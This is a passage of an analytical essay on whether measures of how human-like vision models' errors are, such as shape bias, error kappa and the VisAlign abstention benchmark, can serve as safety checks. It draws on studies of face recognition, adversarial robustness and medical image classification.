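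The table also doesn't test the third premise. It compares people's mistakes with the model's, but a safety check would require people to predict the model's mistakes. A direct test would be to show people new pictures and ask them to predict whether a model will get each one right. If they predicted better for models with a high kappa than for equally accurate models with a low one, that would support the argument much more strongly than a high kappa alone.

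### When shared mistakes are the worst kind

The last column of the table supports the opposite argument. If a person checks each of the model's answers, the dangerous pictures are those both get wrong, and there are three times as many of them at a kappa of 0.5 as at 0. Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025), in *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition*, call total overlap the worst case for human oversight, since ideally people would find the machine's hard cases easy.

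Researchers compared two face-recognition systems with people who judged whether two photographs showed the same person. The set included all 363 pairs that the systems jointly got wrong and 180 that they got right, and three people judged each pair. People rarely mistook two strangers for the same person, so a human check would help catch false matches, which have led to wrongful arrests. People also corrected mistakes by one system more easily than mistakes that both systems made. But on the pairs that the systems got wrong, people agreed with each other no better than chance, so human judgement could not reliably correct every machine error.

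*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) describes a possible drawback of AI systems that make the same mistakes as people. Showing people an AI system's confidence helped them judge when to trust it, but barely improved the decisions they made with its help. The researchers suggest this was because people and the system tended to err on the same cases, so a person who rightly distrusted the system had no better answer to offer.

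Human-like mistakes therefore help someone deciding in advance where to use a model, but someone checking its answers one by one benefits more from mistakes unlike their own, provided they don't simply defer to the machine. Being able to foresee failures matters more for a car, which has to act before anyone can check what it has recognised, than in a clinic where a doctor also reads every scan.

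### Four requirements

A human-likeness score can help make failures predictable or less frequent only if it adds information beyond accuracy, stays consistent across ways of measuring it, keeps its meaning as models grow, and remains informative when models are optimised for it.

**Information beyond accuracy.** To test this, researchers could take a large set of models and fit two formulas:

$$y = a + bA \qquad\text{and}\qquad y = a + bA + cH$$

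Here $y$ is a model's accuracy on unfamiliar or adversarial images, $A$ is its ordinary accuracy and $H$ is its human-likeness score. The score is useful if the second formula predicts $y$ with smaller errors than the first on models that the researchers left out of the fitting. They should leave out whole families at a time, such as all adversarially trained models, so that the score can't improve the predictions just by indicating which family a model belongs to.

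A correlation can be real and still of little practical use. In the study of 118 models by Hoak and colleagues, average neural alignment explained at most 13% of the variance in accuracy under attack. If the models' accuracies have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard error of a prediction that uses the score is

$$\sigma\sqrt{1-R^2} = \sigma\sqrt{0.87} \approx 0.93\,\sigma$$

Suppose accuracy under attack averages 30% with a standard deviation of 15 points. Guessing 30% for every model would give a standard error of 15 points. Using the alignment score reduces this to 14 points, about 7% less. To halve the error, a score would have to explain 75% of the variance, which means a correlation of 0.87.

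In a later version of the study, Hoak and colleagues tested 144 models and the 13% fell to 9%, so the error shrinks by only about 5%. Against the strongest attack, neural alignment explained a statistically insignificant 3% of the variance, and behavioural alignment explained none. None of these figures corrects for ordinary accuracy, so the score may add even less to what a developer already knows.

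A profile of many scores might indicate robustness better than their average does. When Hoak and colleagues mapped the 144 models by their scores on all the benchmarks, the robust models formed a tight cluster and the fragile ones were scattered. They conclude that a specific kind of alignment leads to robustness. But the cluster may reflect only adversarial training, which could also be tested by leaving out whole families of models.

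**Stability.** Researchers could score each model by several reasonable methods and compare the two sources of variation:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2+\sigma_v^2}$$

Here $\sigma_m$ is the spread between models and $\sigma_v$ is the spread of a single model's scores across methods. If these are 15 and 10 points, reliability is 225/325, or 0.69, so nearly a third of the variation comes from the choice of method. CLIP's shape bias moved by 23 points when only the prompts changed. A change of method that shifted every model's score equally would not change their ranking, but it would still invalidate a fixed pass mark.

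A check would also have to use pictures as difficult as those the model will handle in use, because human-likeness can change with difficulty. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, model families ranked differently in human-likeness on mildly and severely altered pictures, although BLIP, a vision-language model trained partly on machine-written captions, stayed close to people on both.

The link between alignment and robustness is unstable too. In the first version of Hoak and colleagues' study, neural benchmarks had steadier and more positive correlations with robustness as attacks grew stronger, while engineering benchmarks had both positive and negative correlations. In the later version, which included more models and used rank correlations, the pattern was reversed.

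A human-likeness score can serve as a safety check on larger models only if it still predicts their failures, which it may stop doing even as scores rise with scale. Researchers can test this by fitting the relation between scores and failures on smaller or older models, then using it to predict the failures of larger or newer ones. The predictions could fail if nearly every large model scores close to people, leaving too little variation to separate safe models from unsafe ones. They could also fail if scores rise for a new reason, such as more training data, that has a different effect on failures.

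A model and a person can agree on pictures of kinds they have seen often and still disagree on pictures unlike any that either has seen, which are the ones a safety check is for. This weakens the optimistic view that the rise in shape bias, up to 87% in ViT-22B, is a sign that models and people are converging and that their remaining differences will shrink with scale. The rise is also specific to one measure, since ViT-22B did badly on fine visual detail.

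Goodhart's law applies as soon as developers have a reason to raise a model's human-likeness score. To test whether the link between human-likeness and robustness survives, researchers could train several versions of one model with increasing pressure to score well, plus controls without that pressure. Suppose that, among ordinary models, ten extra points of human-likeness go with two extra points of robustness. If the link holds, a version that gains 20 points of human-likeness through training should gain about four points of robustness. If it gains none, the score no longer works as a safety check.

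Some researchers propose using their measures both to train models and to check their safety. Xu and colleagues (2024) suggest adding their error measures to the training loss, and Hoak and colleagues suggest optimising for the kinds of alignment that are associated with robustness. Either might improve models, but developers would then need a different measure for the safety check. Keeping test pictures hidden helps somewhat. For *VisAlign*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023) published one set of test pictures and kept a second set closed, but let developers submit models to be tested on it. This prevents developers from training on the hidden pictures, but they can still train on similar ones.

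### Objections

Human vision has its own failures. People recognise faces from their own ethnic group more easily than others, and Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues note that researchers have found the same effect in algorithms. A face-recognition system with this bias would count as more human-like because of it. Defenders of the argument can reply that people guard against known weaknesses, as they do by fitting headlights to cars, but this only works for weaknesses that people admit to and act on. A human-likeness score therefore can't replace a minimum accuracy requirement for every group and condition that matters.

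Some tasks also reward cues that people don't use, such as the surface patterns of fields in satellite images. *GLIMPSE* (2025), which maps the parts of a picture that a vision-language model relies on, includes a case where the model answered correctly using the surface and lines of a sports court, while people looked at the players. The researchers regard the two cues as equally diagnostic. Whether they are depends on the question, since court lines are good evidence of which sport a picture shows but poor evidence that anyone is playing.

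One answer is to compare models with experts instead of laypeople. This is expensive. Lee and colleagues estimate that a chest X-ray test covering 14 diseases would need at least 107 radiologists to keep the error in its human labels within 5%. Comparing models with experts also doesn't fully answer the objection, because a model's value may lie in detecting what experts miss.

A deeper problem is that models and people can make the same choices through different mechanisms. Xu and colleagues suggest this is one reason CNNs resemble people on mildly altered pictures. In those pictures, shape and texture usually go together, so a model that follows texture can agree with a person who follows shape. Severe alterations separate the two cues, and the agreement disappears. A different mechanism matters for safety only if it eventually leads to different answers. Tests could reveal those differences,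 but only if someone thought of the right pictures to use, which a human-likeness score was supposed to make unnecessary.

The last objection is that a system's goals can't be inferred from how it perceives. Lee and colleagues introduce their test as part of AI alignment, the effort to make models act on human goals, preferences and ethical principles. The 2024 paper on error measures goes further, with the stated hope of preparing "a new approach to value alignment". But shared values don't follow from similar vision. A robot could recognise a pedestrian exactly as a person would and still have instructions to drive on. The reasonable reply is that a robot has to detect the pedestrian before any instruction to avoid people can help. Human-like perception could therefore support one part of a safety case, but it can't show that a system will make good use of what it perceives.

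### Finding disagreements and comparing versions

A score too weak to certify a model can still help engineers find problems. They can collect pictures that people classify easily but the model gets confidently wrong, then look for what those pictures have in common. Reznik and colleagues' method of generating pictures on which robust networks disagree is one way to find candidates. Each picture is evidence of a specific failure, so this use works even if the average score predicts nothing. The face-recognition results also suggest sending people the cases on which two systems disagree, since people are better at correcting mistakes that only one system makes than mistakes that both make.

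Comparing versions of a single model avoids some of the problems of comparing different models. Engineers can keep the pictures, prompts and scoring fixed, so a large change probably comes from the update. If each version names either the shape or the texture on 700 cue-conflict images, and shape bias is near 50%, a difference of less than about five percentage points could be chance. This estimate treats the answers as independent. A larger change in either direction is a reason to investigate. A rise isn't necessarily an improvement, since storing a network's numbers with too little precision can raise its shape bias while damaging its vision.

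Developers don't always have the old model to rerun. One measure in the 2024 paper needs only a table of which categories each model confused with which, so it can compare a new version with an old one even if the two were tested on different pictures.

### Deciding when a model should abstain

A classifier trained to recognize ten animals will label even a picture of a truck as one of them, unless it can abstain (decline to answer). Lee and colleagues designed VisAlign to test whether models abstain where people would. It has 900 pictures and ten possible labels, all mammals, including tigers, zebras and humans. A model should classify 300 clear photographs, some with odd backgrounds or adversarial noise. It should abstain on another 400, which show things like trucks, donkeys, drawings, and invented animals that are part elephant and part zebra. The last 200 are cropped or damaged to varying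 degrees. For each of these, 134 people either named an animal or abstained.

The score is the Hellinger distance between people's answers $p$ and the model's probabilities $q$ over 11 options, the ten animals and abstaining:

$$h(p,q) = \sqrt{1-\sum_i\sqrt{p_i q_i}}$$

Identical distributions have a distance of 0, and distributions with no overlap have a distance of 1. For the 700 pictures with a single right answer, which make up most of the test, the formula reduces to $\sqrt{1-\sqrt{q}}$, where $q$ is now the probability that the model gives to that answer. "Alignment" on these pictures therefore measures only the model's confidence in the right answer. For example, a probability of 0.7 gives a distance of 0.40, however the model spreads the other 0.3.

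Lee and colleagues found a strong correlation between this distance and a reliability score, and concluded that alignment can stand in for reliability. In the reliability score, a right decision earns one point, a needless refusal earns none, and a wrong answer loses $c$ points. Both measures use the same human labels, so some correlation was almost inevitable.

The correlation came from models trained only on the ten animals. Two versions of a vision transformer first trained on ImageNet give a different picture. The numbers of wrong answers follow from their reliability scores at different costs:

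| How the transformer decides to abstain | Average distance from people | Right decisions | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its probabilities are spread over many animals | 0.322 | 710 | 174 |
| The picture is far from every training picture | 0.460 | 639 | 66 |

The more human-like version gave more than twice as many wrong answers as the cautious version, but it also made more right decisions, so the choice depends on the penalty $c$ for each mistake. Its reliability is $710-174c$, compared with $639-66c$ for the cautious version, which is more reliable once $c$ exceeds about 0.66. Where a mistake could injure someone, the penalty is surely far higher than that, and the less human-like version would be the better choice.

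The human standard also depends partly on how a benchmark defines its classes. VisAlign requires a model to decline to classify a drawing of an elephant because Lee and colleagues limited the ten classes to realistic photographs. Most people would call the drawing an elephant unless they knew that rule.

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates try to correct doubtful answers instead of withholding them. In their system, a ResNet-50 classifies a medical image, and a second model uses the ResNet's probabilities to predict whether the answer is wrong. If it predicts a mistake, a third model predicts whether that mistake is human-like. The system keeps the original answer if the predicted mistake is human-like. Otherwise, it replaces a benign diagnosis with the most probable malignant one, or vice versa.

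On 1,512 pictures of skin lesions, mistakes across that line fell by 34%, from about 220 to 145. On prostate tissue they fell by 12.6%. The correction adds less than 2% to the running time and doesn't require retraining the original network. However, about a third of the skin answers that the second model marked as wrong were right, so the system can also overturn a correct diagnosis.

"Non-human" here means only that a mistake crosses the line between benign and malignant. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates acknowledge that people make some of these mistakes too, and say that their target is harmful errors. A doctor can mistake a melanoma for a harmless mole, and a system that left this error uncorrected because it was human-like would be less safe. The harm a mistake would do is a better guide to which answers to correct than its resemblance to a human mistake.
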